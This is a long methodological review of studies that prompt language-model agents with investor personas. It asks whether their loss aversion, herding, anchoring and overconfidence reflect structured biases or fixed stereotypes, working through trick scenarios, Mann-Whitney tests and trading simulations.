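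A correlation of zero would not show that the bias is a stereotype, however, because 100 agents with identical profiles and no memory have no stable differences for a correlation to detect. A better experiment would use perhaps twenty versions of the loss-averse profile, from mild to severe, and test each on all eight tasks. If the bias is structured, versions that produce a higher λ should also produce more of the other effects the theory ties to λ, and should not change herding.

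Another option is to set the traits independently. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) does this with six personality traits. Each prompt describes a trait as high, describes it as low, or leaves it out. The paper then compares the correlations between the simulated traits with those among 500 people from five countries and regions. If the prompts combine the traits in a balanced way, any correlation in the answers must come from how the model responds to the profiles, not from the mix of profiles. The same design would work for loss aversion and herding.

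In simulated political surveys, a shared label can make answers more strongly correlated than they are among people. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three models the demographic and political profiles of real American respondents. The models' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three, differed most from people, so the problem isn't limited to older models. Rescaling the answers to match each party's real results removed the excess gap between the parties, but it couldn't reproduce how opinions are related among members of the same party.

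Bang and colleagues got better results by giving each simulated person stable individual features, such as an interest in politics, a set of values, and some disagreements with the party. They also found that a higher temperature lowers correlations, but by making the answers more random. With such remedies, one model's answers to a repeated question were only 33 to 59% as consistent as people's answers ten days apart. The near-zero correlations for anchoring could likewise mean that anchoring is a separate bias, or just that the scores are noisy. Yee and Sharma would need to show that an agent's anchoring score is repeatable. It is also unclear how they would calculate a score for each agent, because their measure is a correlation across many valuations and the main design counts one observation per agent.

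### Are the predicted relations right?

Theory does not clearly predict the positive relation between λ and the disposition effect. The usual argument relies on the curvature of the value function, which makes people cautious about gains and willing to gamble to recover a loss, so they sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. Loss aversion, which λ measures, is a different part of the theory. Barberis and Xiong (2009), in *What Drives the Disposition Effect?*, found mathematically that an investor who cares about annual gains and losses often shows no disposition effect. The theory predicts the effect more reliably if the investor cares about gains and losses only on selling. Yee and Sharma would have to say which version they mean before the correlation of +0.42 could count as a success.

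Human data do not suggest strong links between biases either. *The persistence of cognitive biases in financial decisions across economic groups* measured ten biases in 3,346 people and found them largely uncorrelated, apart from two forms of overconfidence that depend partly on the other measures. This doesn't contradict the +0.42, because the list of biases is different and noise weakens correlations in human data. But it does mean that agreement with theory and resemblance to people need to be tested separately.

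Even if the predictions are correct, work on personality tests casts doubt on Yee and Sharma's argument that pure pattern matching can't generate theoretically consistent parameters across contexts. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave models 20 personality answers from each of 816 people in China and asked them to fill in nine other questionnaires as that person. The correlations in the models' answers closely followed the human ones (R² above 0.88) but were stronger. Gemini 2.5's correlations rose by 1.42 for each unit of human correlation.

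Liu and colleagues interpret this as psychological reasoning, partly because a method based on similar wording did much worse. But a model could also have learnt from text how an anxious person is supposed to answer, which would explain why the simulated people are more consistent than real ones. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on smaller open models with data from 272 Taiwanese students. In the larger of these models, the exaggeration remained after they corrected for measurement error in the human answers.

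Hsu and colleagues also looked at the models' internal activations. They compared two 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, only one of which was trained to follow instructions. Both gave answers that exaggerated the human correlations, but only the instruction-trained version had an internal arrangement of traits that clearly resembled the human pattern (0.66 on their measure, against 0.13 for the other). So models that give broadly similar answers can differ considerably in how they arrange traits internally, at least on this measure.

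The correlation test is also easy to pass, because a model can get the sign of the correlation between overconfidence and herding right without taking into account how good the trader's signal is or how much the crowd knows.

### The trick scenarios

The adversarial scenarios are a more direct test because they change the circumstances. Yee and Sharma wrote ten for each bias, 80 in all, and the paper prints 12. Each has a rule for passing, which often requires the model to give the right reason as well as make the right choice.

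| Bias | Pass rates of the four models | Yee and Sharma's rating of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Herding | 85–95% | Strong |
| Loss aversion | 79–88% | Strong |
| Extrapolation | 72–81% | Strong |
| Disposition effect | 65–88% | Weak |
| Overconfidence | 58–71% | Directional |
| Probability weighting | 51–65% | Moderate |
| Anchoring | 8–18% | Strong |
| Representativeness | 5–15% | Weak |

Yee and Sharma require a pass rate of at least 70% for a "moderate" rating, but they give probability weighting that rating even though no model reaches 70% on it. They also keep the "strong" rating for anchoring, although its best score is 18% and in an appendix they attribute the models' anchoring to pattern matching.

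It is less obvious that the scenarios test for stereotypes at all, because a scenario can separate a structured bias from a stereotype only if the two lead to different answers. Three of the printed scenarios include cases where they do and cases where they don't.

### A perfect signal against a crowd

In one herding scenario, the agent has a private signal that is 100% accurate and points to A, but 15 of the 16 previous participants chose B. The right answer is A. A stereotyped herder copies the crowd and picks B. An agent with a structured herding bias gives the crowd too much weight, but no finite weight can outweigh a signal that is certain, so it still picks A. The scenario therefore separates the two, and the high pass rates are evidence against a habit of always copying, if the herding profile was active.

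A pass doesn't show that the model has any bias, because an unbiased agent also picks A. Detecting a bias requires a weaker signal. Suppose the signal is 80% accurate, which gives odds of 4 to 1 for A, and the crowd's choices, read correctly, give odds of 2 to 1 for B. An unbiased agent picks A. A herding agent that counts the crowd's evidence three times puts the odds for B at 8 to 1 and picks B. If the signal's accuracy rises to 99%, it gives odds of 99 to 1 for A and the herding agent switches to A, while an agent that always copies the crowd still picks B. Asking such questions at a range of accuracies would show where the model switches, and a stronger herding profile should move that point. The printed scenario tests only the easy end of the range, and the words "perfect signal" strongly hint at the answer.

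### A bankrupt firm with a $200 anchor

The anchoring scenario describes an asset that trades at $200. The firm has just announced bankruptcy, and the liquidation value is $5. A model passes if it values the asset at $10 or less.

Yee and Sharma's own formula for anchoring is

valuation = anchor + α × (true value − anchor),

where α is below 1 for anyone who adjusts too little. Here that gives 200 − 195α. To get down to $10, α has to be at least 0.974, which means almost no anchoring. An agent that adjusts halfway, with α = 0.5, says $102.50 and fails. The theory of the bias and the stereotype both predict failure, so a low pass rate cannot distinguish them. It may only confirm that the models anchor.

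People also anchor on uninformative numbers. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* recounts Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, in which a wheel of fortune landed on a number and people then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel landed on 10 and 45 when it landed on 65. *Influencing Pain Inferences Using Random Numerical Anchoring* reports a randomized trial with a similar wheel, in which people who landed on 8 rated a patient's pain much higher than those who landed on 2. The effect of random numbers may be weaker than these examples suggest. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found a large effect overall (0.825 standard deviations) but a reduced or absent one for random numbers. Even so, psychologists count being influenced by an irrelevant number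 as anchoring, so it isn't a sign that someone is imitating the bias.

An anchor can also have no effect when a model can already produce the correct answer. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave models the survey answers of real people and asked them to respond as those people would to a version of the question about African countries. Three models gave the correct figure of 54 in about 93% to nearly 100% of cases, whatever the anchor. Models probably do not often miss a $5 value printed in the prompt, but Yee and Sharma do not give separate results for this scenario.

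A more useful test would vary the anchor. If an agent values the firm at $102.50 after an anchor of $200, then α is 0.5, and the same agent should value it at $52.50 after an anchor of $100. If it did, that would be much better evidence of a structured bias than passing or failing the original test.

The anchoring result may also be an off-target effect. None of the six profiles describes an anchoring investor, yet Yee and Sharma credit the loss-averse one with raising the anchoring correlation to 0.67. Disliking losses doesn't imply relying on starting numbers. Zhang and Ma describe a general way this can happen. A prompt that makes someone 65 may also suggest retirement, poor health or a lower income, because these go together in the training text. Similarly, a profile about painful losses could suggest someone who is bad with numbers.

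This claim is hard to reconcile with the correlations. If the loss-averse profile raised λ and anchoring by the reported effect sizes, 1.82 and 1.43, the two should correlate at about 0.26 in the pooled sample. But Yee and Sharma say all of anchoring's correlations are within 0.12 of zero. Perhaps a different profile raised anchoring, or noise in the agent-level scores hid the correlation.

### A gamble with two descriptions

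The loss aversion scenario first offers an even chance to win $150 or lose $100. It then presents an "alternative frame", which is a choice between a certain $100 and a risk for $150. Yee and Sharma say that the two are equivalent, that a correct reasoner accepts both gambles, and that any consistent choice passes.

The two gambles are not equivalent on the natural reading. The first is worth +$25 on average. In the second, an even chance of $150 or nothing is worth $75, less than the certain $100. A proper reframing would add $100 to both outcomes of the first gamble, giving a choice between a certain $100 and a coin toss for $250 or nothing. The table assumes, as in the earlier coin-toss example, that agents value money linearly and measure gains and losses from what they had before the offer.

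| Agent | First gamble | Printed alternative | Result | Corrected alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | accepts | takes the $100 | fails | tosses | passes |
| λ = 2.25 | refuses | takes the $100 | passes | tosses | fails |
| Stereotyped cautious investor | refuses | takes the $100 | passes | takes the $100 | passes |

The stereotype passes both versions. The agent with no loss aversion fails the printed version, even though it makes the best choice each time. The agent with structured loss aversion fails the corrected version for doing what the theory predicts, which is refusing a gamble that includes a loss and accepting it when the loss is removed. The pass rates of 79 to 88% cover ten scenarios, and the others may be better. If the others follow the same structure, as Yee and Sharma say they do, a high score on them is weak evidence against a stereotype.

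### The other scenarios, and the missing profile

The disposition scenarios have related faults. In one, selling the losing share brings a small tax benefit. But even the biased models in this study strongly preferred to sell losers, and a model that sells losers out of habit would pass. In another, the firm whose share has risen has lost a major contract, and the right answer is to sell the share. An investor who always sells winners would make the same choice, though the pass rule also requires a reason based on the firm's condition. A third scenario wrongly describes the disposition effect as a reluctance to sell winners.

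In the extrapolation scenario, monthly returns alternate between gains and losses, the latest is +12%, and a model passes if it forecasts a loss. The paper's formula for extrapolation adds θ times the latest deviation to the average return. The average here is about 2%, so the forecast is positive for any θ above zero. If the models passed this scenario as often as they passed the whole set, they responded to the pattern and did not apply a fixed θ. That is some evidence against a simple habit, but it also counts against the idea that the profile sets a stable parameter. The prompt also makes the task easier by pointing out that every rise was followed by a fall.

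The natural test for overconfidence would compare the ranges a model gives for volatile and steady firms. One scenario instead lists eight very uneven quarterly earnings figures and asks for a range that should contain the next one 80% of the time. A sensible range is about $6.4 million wide, and a model passes if its range is at least $5 million wide. An overconfident agent that treats the variance as half its true size would give a range of about $4.5 million and fail, even if it gave a much narrower range for a steady firm. A single pass mark can't show whether the range widens with volatility, which is what distinguishes structured overconfidence from a habit of giving narrow ranges.

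Yee and Sharma also don't say which profile was active when the models answered. The high scores on herding are evidence about an induced bias only if the matching biased profile was active. Under the rational profile, they would just show that the models can handle a perfect signal.

The pass rates of 5 to 15% on representativeness fit a biased profile better than the rational one. One scenario describes a healthcare firm with an exciting story, revenue of $2 million, expenses of $15 million and debt of $50 million. A model passes if it rates the firm's quality at 4 out of 10 or lower. If the story alone deserves a 9 and the accounts a 1, the average weight measured under the rational profile, 0.42 for the story against 1 for the accounts, gives a rating of about 3.4, which passes. GPT-4o-mini's weight of 1.08 for the story under a biased profile gives about 5.2, which fails. But the low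 pass rates would also fit a measure of representativeness that does not carry over from one task to another. Running every scenario with the matching profile, with the rational one and with none would show which explanation is right.

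## Thirty-two simulated traders with combined traits: when do they change strategy?

Yee and Koh gave each agent one profile and asked it isolated questions. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a combination of four traits and had the agents trade for a simulated year, to test whether the traits would make them change trading strategy when behavioral finance predicts they should. The loss-averse profile had a clear effect in all four models, but its wording was close to an instruction. The other three traits had little detectable effect.

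### The simulation

Each agent follows one of two trading styles. A fundamental trader judges a company by its finances, such as its debts and cash flow. A technical trader looks for patterns in prices and trading volume. Each agent also has four traits, each of which comes in two versions: loss aversion, herding, sensitivity to relative wealth (how much richer the agent would be under the other style) and sensitivity to mispricing (the gap between a share's price and what the company seems to be worth).

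The simulation has one agent for each of the 2⁵ = 32 combinations of four traits and a starting style, each with two options. The design is crossed, so for any trait, 16 agents have it and 16 don't, and the other traits are equally common in both groups.

The agents start with the same wealth, half in cash and half spread over five US stocks, including Microsoft and Caterpillar. They trade every day through 2024 at real prices, which their trades don't affect. Every ten trading days, each agent decides whether to switch style. The prompt sets the goal of maximizing profit and lists the agent's holdings, the average profit of the opposite style and the number of agents following each style. Li and colleagues ran the simulation with GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, which are all old models now.

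Each trait description has a core belief and a list of tendencies. For the loss-averse agent, losses "feel more painful than equal gains". The herding agent believes majority behavior "conveys information and a sense of safety". The agent sensitive to relative wealth will "favor catch-up choices" when it falls behind. The agent sensitive to mispricing thinks large deviations from fundamentals "are unsustainable".

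The version of each trait that the paper calls "neutral" describes the opposite of the bias. An agent without loss aversion should "cut losers decisively", and one without herding should "willingly take minority positions". A difference between the two versions could therefore come from either text.

### Four scores and one test

Li and colleagues calculate a score for each trait from an agent's ten-day reviews. Write R_t for the agent's return over period t.

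- The loss aversion score is the average of max(0, R_{t−1} − R_t) over the reviews at which the agent kept its style. It is high if the agent stays after its return has dropped.
- The herding score is the average share of agents following the style that the agent switches to.
- The relative wealth score is the average, over the agent's switches, of how far the other style's return exceeded its own. A switch away from the better style counts as zero.
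- The mispricing score uses an estimate of how far prices are from value at each switch. It adds up the estimates for switches to the fundamental style and subtracts those for switches to the technical style.

A Mann-Whitney test then compares every agent that has the trait with every agent that doesn't, for 16 × 16 = 256 pairs. The statistic U is the number of pairs in which the agent with the trait scores higher, with ties counted as half. If the trait made no difference, U would be about 128. For loss aversion in GPT-4o-mini, U is 214, so the loss-averse agent outscores the "neutral" one in about 84% of pairs.

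The table gives these percentages, with p-values in brackets. The last column shows a control group of agents that follow fixed rules and use no language model.

| Trait | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini | DeepSeek | Qwen | Rule-based agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 84% (0.0003) | 79% (0.002) | 76% (0.004) | 79% (0.002) | 78% (0.003) |
| Herding | 55% (0.33) | 54% (0.34) | 55% (0.31) | 68% (0.04) | 81% (0.002) |
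| Relative wealth | 68% (0.04) | 59% (0.19) | 51% (0.45) | 51% (0.48) | 87% (0.0003) |
| Mispricing | 61% (0.15) | 48% (0.59) | 47% (0.63) | 51% (0.48) | 72% (0.016) |

Six of the 16 tests on language models pass at the usual threshold of 0.05, but running more tests makes it more likely that some will pass by luck. A Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.003. Three results meet this stricter threshold, all for loss aversion, and DeepSeek's loss aversion result narrowly misses it. The other two, for herding in Qwen and relative wealth in GPT-4o-mini, are much weaker. Even if herding, relative wealth and mispricing had no effect in any model, the chance of at least two passes in 12 independent tests would be about 12%.

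The failures are also inconclusive. With only 16 agents in each group, those with the trait have to win about 67% of the pairs to pass, so the test could easily miss a modest effect. The test also assumes that the agents are independent, which is not fully true because they see the same prices and the same counts of how many agents follow each style.

### What the two controls establish

The rule-based agents passed all four tests. Without this control, the language models' failures might only mean that the scores couldn't detect the traits, or that 32 agents were too few to detect even a strong effect.

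For the other control, Li and colleagues removed the traits and divided the agents into two groups at random. None of the four scores differed significantly between the groups in any model, and the lowest p-value was 0.17. The method therefore doesn't seem to produce false positives easily.

This doesn't show that the scores measure the right thing. If the two groups differ only by chance, almost any score will show no difference, even a meaningless one. A harder test would be a placebo profile, such as one describing a trader who dislikes changing routines, with no mention of losses. If it raised the loss aversion score as much as the loss-averse profile did, the score would not be specific to loss aversion.

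The agents without traits could also have served as a no-profile baseline, to show whether the loss-averse text raised the score or the "neutral" text lowered it. The paper doesn't report that comparison.

### What raises the loss aversion score

The loss-averse profile includes an instruction to "postpone major switches and decisions" after losses, which is almost exactly what the score measures. No other profile is as direct about when to switch, which may be why only loss aversion worked in all four models. The models could simply be obeying the instruction, as when a prompt tells a model to refuse every gamble.

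The score also isn't specific to losses. An agent that earns 5% and then 3% has a decline of two points despite making money both times, while an agent that loses 4% twice in a row has no decline at the second review. Li and colleagues say that a loss-averse agent should behave differently above and below the break-even point, but their score doesn't account for that point.

A general reluctance to switch can also raise the score. Suppose an agent has ten reviews, five after its return fell by 4 points and five after it rose.

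| Agent | Stays after a fall | Stays after a rise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches after three of the falls | 2 | 5 | 1.1 |
| Switches after two falls and two rises | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Never switches | 5 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Switches after two of the rises | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |

The agent that never switches ignores losses, yet it scores higher than the one that reacts to bad results. Only the agent in the bottom row is more inclined to stay after a fall than after a rise. The "neutral" profile encourages agents to drop what isn't working, so a general reluctance to switch in the loss-averse group could explain much of the difference. Li and colleagues could check this by reporting how often each group switched after a loss and after a gain.

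Daily trading may affect the score, because the profile is also in the daily prompt, where it encourages agents to "hold or even add to losers". If this makes their returns swing more, the falls will be larger and the score will rise, even if the agents switch at the same times. Doubling the swings in the example would double every score.

### Why the other traits may have failed

The herding score averages over an agent's switches, so it ignores decisions to stay. An agent that starts in the majority and remains there all year may be a perfect conformist, but it has no switches to average. The paper doesn't explain how such an agent is scored.

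The test also can't detect herding that both groups share. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents choose from 48 unfamiliar songs and decide which to recommend. The agents saw how many recommendations each song already had in some runs, but not in one run per model. Seeing the counts significantly changed the pattern of recommendations in all 13 models, including GPT-4o-mini. The agents' profiles described their background and taste in music, not a tendency to herd.

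GPT-4o-mini may therefore have followed the crowd somewhat in both of Li and colleagues' groups. Their result suggests that the herding profile added little, but they conclude that three of the models fail to incorporate herd behavior. To support that stronger claim, they would need to run the same simulation with the style counts hidden, as Hashemi and colleagues did with the songs.

The cue was probably clear enough. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports that a herd effect found in earlier work shrank, and sometimes vanished, when agents had to infer other agents' opinions from a discussion instead of reading a count. Li and colleagues stated the counts outright, which should have made herding easier to produce.

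A more basic fault of the mispricing score is that it can count the effect of later news as mispricing. A formula predicts a share's return over the next 20 trading days from the company's market value and cash flow, and the "mispricing" is the gap between that prediction and the actual return. If the formula predicts 2% and good news that no agent could have known about lifts the share by 12%, the gap is 10 points, even if the price was sensible on the day of the switch.

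The printed switching prompt also omits an estimate of fair value and the number of shares each company has issued, which an agent would need to work out the company's market value. (Some of the agents' explanations for daily trades do mention a mispricing figure, so they may have seen one elsewhere.) The failure of all four models on this trait is therefore weak evidence about the profile. The rule-based agents did pass, but the paper doesn't print their rules, so it is unclear whether they had information the language models lacked.

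### Results that the crossed design could provide

The crossed design implies that the loss-averse text must have done something the other texts did not, though this could still be a fixed habit of staying put. If the profiles only set off a generic stereotype, most agents without loss aversion would show it too, since 12 of those 16 are prone to herding, sensitive to relative wealth, or both. (This leaves aside sensitivity to mispricing, which is hardly a bias.) The loss-averse agents could outscore the remaining four every time but would only break even with the 12, so they would win at most about 62.5% of the pairs. The reported figures are 76 to 84%.

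This argument assumes that the stereotype is all or nothing. If it grew stronger with each added bias, the loss-averse agents could win more often, but then the herding profile should also raise the loss aversion score. The design is well suited to detecting such off-target effects because the groups with and without herding are balanced on everything else. Four traits and four scores allow 16 comparisons for each model. Li and colleagues report only the four that match a trait to its own score, though the same data would supply the other 12.

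The traits may also have interfered with each other. After a bad period in which the other style did well, the loss-averse text favors waiting, while the relative wealth text favors catching up. Half the agents sensitive to relative wealth had both texts. Analyzing only the 16 agents without loss aversion would show whether sensitivity to relative wealth has an effect without this conflict, but the groups compared would have only eight agents each, so the simulation would need to be run several times.

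### Imitation, reputation or the same information

Even a high herding score wouldn't explain why the agents moved together. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) say that an investor herds if they would have made an investment without knowing about other people's decisions, but drop it when they learn that others have stayed out (or the reverse). If everyone sells shares because interest rates rise, they are reacting to the same news, which Bikhchandani and Sharma call "spurious herding".

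Agreement can be mistaken for herding, particularly when every agent runs on the same model. In a simulated freight market, *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) found that the agents "share a prior rather than observe one another", so they can agree from the start without imitation. At one review in August, 25 of Li and colleagues' agents followed the technical style and 7 the fundamental style. An agent that switched to the technical style at that point would get a herding score of about 0.78, whether it copied the others or read the prices the same way.

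Real imitation also has several possible causes. Other investors may know something the imitator doesn't, a fund manager may fear being wrong alone, or a person may like to conform. Bikhchandani and Sharma conclude that data on holdings and prices can't separate these motives. In *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo*, Ishbulatov (2026) proposes training simulated traders on records of real ones, but likewise accepts that a program can learn to reproduce correlated trades without showing what caused them.

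The core belief in Li and colleagues' herding profile combines information, safety, reputation and regret, so even a strong effect would not show which motive mattered. Researchers could isolate the motives by giving each its own profile and varying the circumstances relevant to it. An agent that follows others for their information should stop if it learns that they chose at random. One that follows them to protect its reputation should do so less when nobody will see its choice.

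Hansen and Lee (2025) identify herding more directly in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each trader has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Each trader states what it would do after a good signal and after a bad one. It is herding if it would buy in both cases and most earlier traders bought.

This design also showed that two agents chose to buy regardless of their signal after four sales in a row had pushed the price down to 15.52. One of them explained that the asset was worth 30 even with a bad signal, a figure that takes no account of the earlier sales. This explanation suggests that the agent was ignoring the crowd, although its choice looked like a bet against it.

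In one version of the experiment, herding was the best choice in just over a third of decisions, but the four models, all older ones from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, never herded. Hansen and Lee then added profiles, including a "human" one whose decisions are "partly driven by greed and fear", and the results barely changed. The task may explain why these results differ from those of the song experiment, since a model can calculate a value from a signal of known accuracy but not from a list of song titles. None of these profiles described a tendency to follow others, so the experiment doesn't show whether Li and colleagues' herding text would make an agent disregard its own signal.

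## Profiles followed through 102 trading days: fixed habits and unstable choices

Testing whether a profile produces the same behavior every time requires repeating the same situation. In *THEATRON*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had each model trade the same 102 days five times under each profile. The profiles changed the models' choices in every comparison with the baseline. But under some profiles the models repeated one action day after day, and under others their results varied widely between runs.

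### The trading task

The models traded Apple and Tesla shares separately, at real prices from January 2 to May 30, 2025. Each day's prompt contained the price, its change since the day before, any news and company filings, and the result of the previous decision. The model answered BUY, HOLD or SELL. The three profiles described an overconfident, a loss-averse and a herding trader. Wang and colleagues tried each profile alone, with a worked example, and with an instruction to reason step by step.

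The experiment used GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, all small or aging models by now. With two stocks and five runs of each combination, there were 360 runs with profiles. Another 40 runs had no profile, so this experiment has the baseline that the study of eight investor biases lacked.

The scoring is unusual. If c_t is the price on day t, the day's return is

r_t = g × ln(c_{t+1}/c_t),

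where g is +1 for BUY, 0 for HOLD and −1 for SELL. The trader then starts again with nothing, and never owns a share from one day to the next. In ordinary trading, holding means keeping the shares one has, and selling means getting out. Here HOLD is the safe choice, and SELL is a bet on a falling price that is as risky as BUY. The prompt with the profile alone doesn't explain this, so a model could work it out only from its daily results.

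### Every profile changed the choices

Wang and colleagues made 24 comparisons, each between a profile without an example or reasoning instruction and the baseline for the same model and stock. The distance between two runs is the share of days on which their actions differ. The test subtracts the average distance between runs in the same group from the average distance between runs in different groups. It repeats this calculation for all 252 ways of dividing the ten runs into two groups of five. If the profile had no effect, the real division would be no more likely than any other to give the largest result.

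Swapping the names of the two groups doesn't change the result, so each of the 252 divisions has a counterpart with the same result, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.0079. All 24 comparisons reached it. The profiles clearly had an effect in every case, but the effects varied greatly in size despite the identical p-values. With Apple, the overconfident profile made a difference of 0.975 in Qwen3-8B, close to the maximum of 1, while the loss-averse profile made a difference of only 0.083 in GPT-5.4-mini. When Wang and colleagues compared cumulative returns instead of actions, 21 of the 24 differences were significant.

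They also checked whether each change went in the direction the bias predicts. An overconfident trader should trade more, so they counted the days without a HOLD. A herding trader should follow the trend, which they defined as buying after a rise and selling after a fall. For loss aversion, they measured how much more often the model held after a loss than after a gain. The first two columns below give the percentage of days without the profile and with it. The last column gives the change from the baseline in percentage points.

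| Model and stock | Trading, overconfident profile | Trend-following, herding profile | Extra holding after losses, loss-averse profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Apple | 3.5 → 100.0 | 3.6 → 64.4 | −61.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, Tesla | 6.1 → 100.0 | 5.9 → 72.7 | +33.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, Apple | 24.1 → 99.8 | 16.6 → 72.3 | −22.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, Tesla | 41.6 → 100.0 | 32.7 → 85.5 | −27.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Apple | 10.0 → 61.4 | 9.1 → 63.8 | 0.0 |
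| GPT-5.4-mini, Tesla | 24.9 → 74.9 | 22.2 → 78.0 | +27.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, Apple | 58.0 → 100.0 | 38.4 → 82.6 | −46.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, Tesla | 77.5 → 100.0 | 59.0 → 91.3 | −25.7 |

The overconfident profile raised trading by 22.5 to 96.5 points, and the herding profile raised trend-following by 32.3 to 66.7 points. Both effects are large, but the profiles come close to being direct instructions to trade this way. The overconfident profile describes a trader with "a strong tendency to overtrade", and the herding profile describes one who feels compelled to buy when prices rise and sells when they fall. Following instructions could explain these results, as it could explain the partial agreement with theory that Li and colleagues found in style switching.

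The trend-following figures also partly measure how much a model trades. A HOLD never counts as following the trend, and without a profile the models held on most days in six of the eight cases. When they did trade, they already followed the trend about two thirds of the time or more. A model that bought every day would score about 50% on a share that rises half the time, because it would match the trend whenever the price had just risen. Such buying could explain most of Qwen3-8B's increase on Apple, from 3.6% to 64.4%, but not Gemini's 91.3% on Tesla, where the actions must have changed with the price. Even so, following a price is a loose measure of herding, because a trader might do it without considering what other investors know.

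### Why well-separated profiles can still be fixed habits

Wang and colleagues' main measure is the between/within ratio. This is the average distance between runs with different profiles, divided by the average distance between runs with the same profile. A ratio near 1 means that two profiles differ no more than two runs of one profile do. A second measure, entropy, describes how varied the actions in a run are. If p(a) is the share of days with action a, the entropy is

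H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a).

It is 0 when a model always does the same thing, and about 1.10 when it uses all three actions equally often.

Imagine four trading days, two profiles and two runs of each.

| | Repetitive traders | Varied traders |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, run 1 | buy, buy, buy, buy | buy, sell, hold, buy |
| Overconfident, run 2 | buy, buy, buy, hold | buy, sell, hold, hold |
| Loss-averse, run 1 | hold, hold, hold, hold | hold, buy, sell, hold |
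| Loss-averse, run 2 | hold, hold, hold, sell | hold, buy, sell, sell |
| Distance within a profile | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Distance between profiles | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Between/within ratio | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Average entropy | 0.28 | 1.04 |

Among the repetitive traders, two runs of the same profile differ on one day in four, so the distance within a profile is 0.25. Of the four pairs of runs from different profiles, three differ every day and one differs on three days out of four, so the average distance between profiles is 0.94. The varied traders change their actions from day to day but have the same distances, and therefore the same ratio, so the two columns differ only in entropy.

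A high ratio is evidence against a generic stereotype, but two fixed habits can produce a high ratio as easily as two structured biases can. High entropy doesn't prove structure either, since random choices also produce it.

In the real experiment, the most repetitive models tended to look the best separated. Across 20 combinations of model, prompt and stock, entropy and the ratio for cumulative returns had a correlation of −0.72. Repetition is more likely to raise the ratio by increasing the distance between different profiles than by making runs of the same profile more alike. Entropy had almost no correlation with the distance between runs of the same profile (0.03, though 20 cases give only a rough estimate). If one trader always buys and another always holds, the gap between their cumulative returns is the whole movement of the share price. When traders vary their actions, their cumulative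 returns are more likely to cross.

### Buying every day

Gemini-2.5-Flash under the overconfident profile is the clearest case of action collapse, in which a profile produces one repeated action regardless of new information. With Tesla, all five runs chose BUY on all 102 days, after both rises and falls, even at a temperature of 1.0. Every run therefore ended with the same return of −9.05%, and the profile would get a perfect score in a study that measured only stability.

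The profile does not favor buying over selling. A trader who trusts their own reading of the market should sell just as boldly when the news is bad. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with BioMarin, a biotechnology company, and with Apple from June to October 2025, when Apple's share price rose 30.5% after falling 17.4% in the first period. Gemini bought every day in both tests. Qwen3-8B bought every day in the second Apple period and on 99.4% of days with BioMarin. These models have probably learned a stereotype of the overconfident trader as a buyer, and they applied it whether share prices were rising or falling.

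Qwen3-14B also became repetitive under the loss-averse profile. Wang and colleagues describe the result as repeated holding, but the returns with the profile alone don't fit that description, because always holding would return zero. Qwen3-14B averaged +19.3% on Apple and +8.3% on Tesla, close to the 19.2% and 9.05% that selling every day would have earned. It chose SELL on 76% of days with BioMarin and 77% in the second Apple period. The model may have treated selling as a cautious way to leave the market, when it was making a risky bet on most days.

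In the second Apple period, Gemini's five herding runs were also identical, but this wasn't action collapse, because the actions changed from day to day and matched the direction of the price 95% of the time. The model was responding to circumstances, although a one-line rule from the profile would be enough to produce this behavior. A structured herding bias should also depend on how strong the evidence against the crowd is. Wang and colleagues could test that by keeping the price change fixed and making the company news better or worse.

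### Unstable choices

GPT-5.4-mini had the opposite problem. Its five overconfident runs on Apple returned between −27.3% and +11.7%. Its overconfident runs on the two stocks had an average entropy of 1.03, close to the maximum. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model reacted to each day's cues or acted randomly instead of sticking to a policy.

The returns may exaggerate the instability, because a few different choices on days with large price moves can change the total a lot. Across all three profiles, two GPT-5.4-mini runs with the same profile and wording differed on 16% of Apple days, which is the same figure as for Qwen3-14B. (The average could hide a higher figure for the overconfident profile.)

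The model also had little information to help it stay consistent. Each day's prompt included the latest decision, its result and the total return so far, but no earlier choices or reasoning, so a plan from the previous week would have been lost. People who share a bias don't all make the same trades, so a realistic simulation shouldn't be judged by whether its runs are identical.

### A loss aversion test that could not succeed

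The loss-averse profile increased holding after losses in only two of the eight cases. None of the effects was significant, but the test had too few runs for any effect to reach significance. It pairs each loss-averse run with a baseline run and calculates the difference. It then flips the signs of the differences in every possible combination and counts how often the average is at least as large in size as the observed one. Five differences have 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

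Five of the eight cases reached that minimum, and all five went in the opposite direction from the one expected. In every pair of runs, the loss-averse profile made the model less inclined to hold after a loss, relative to its behavior after a gain. This agrees with the profile, which describes a trader who often leaves positions early and is less comfortable with losing trades than with winning ones.

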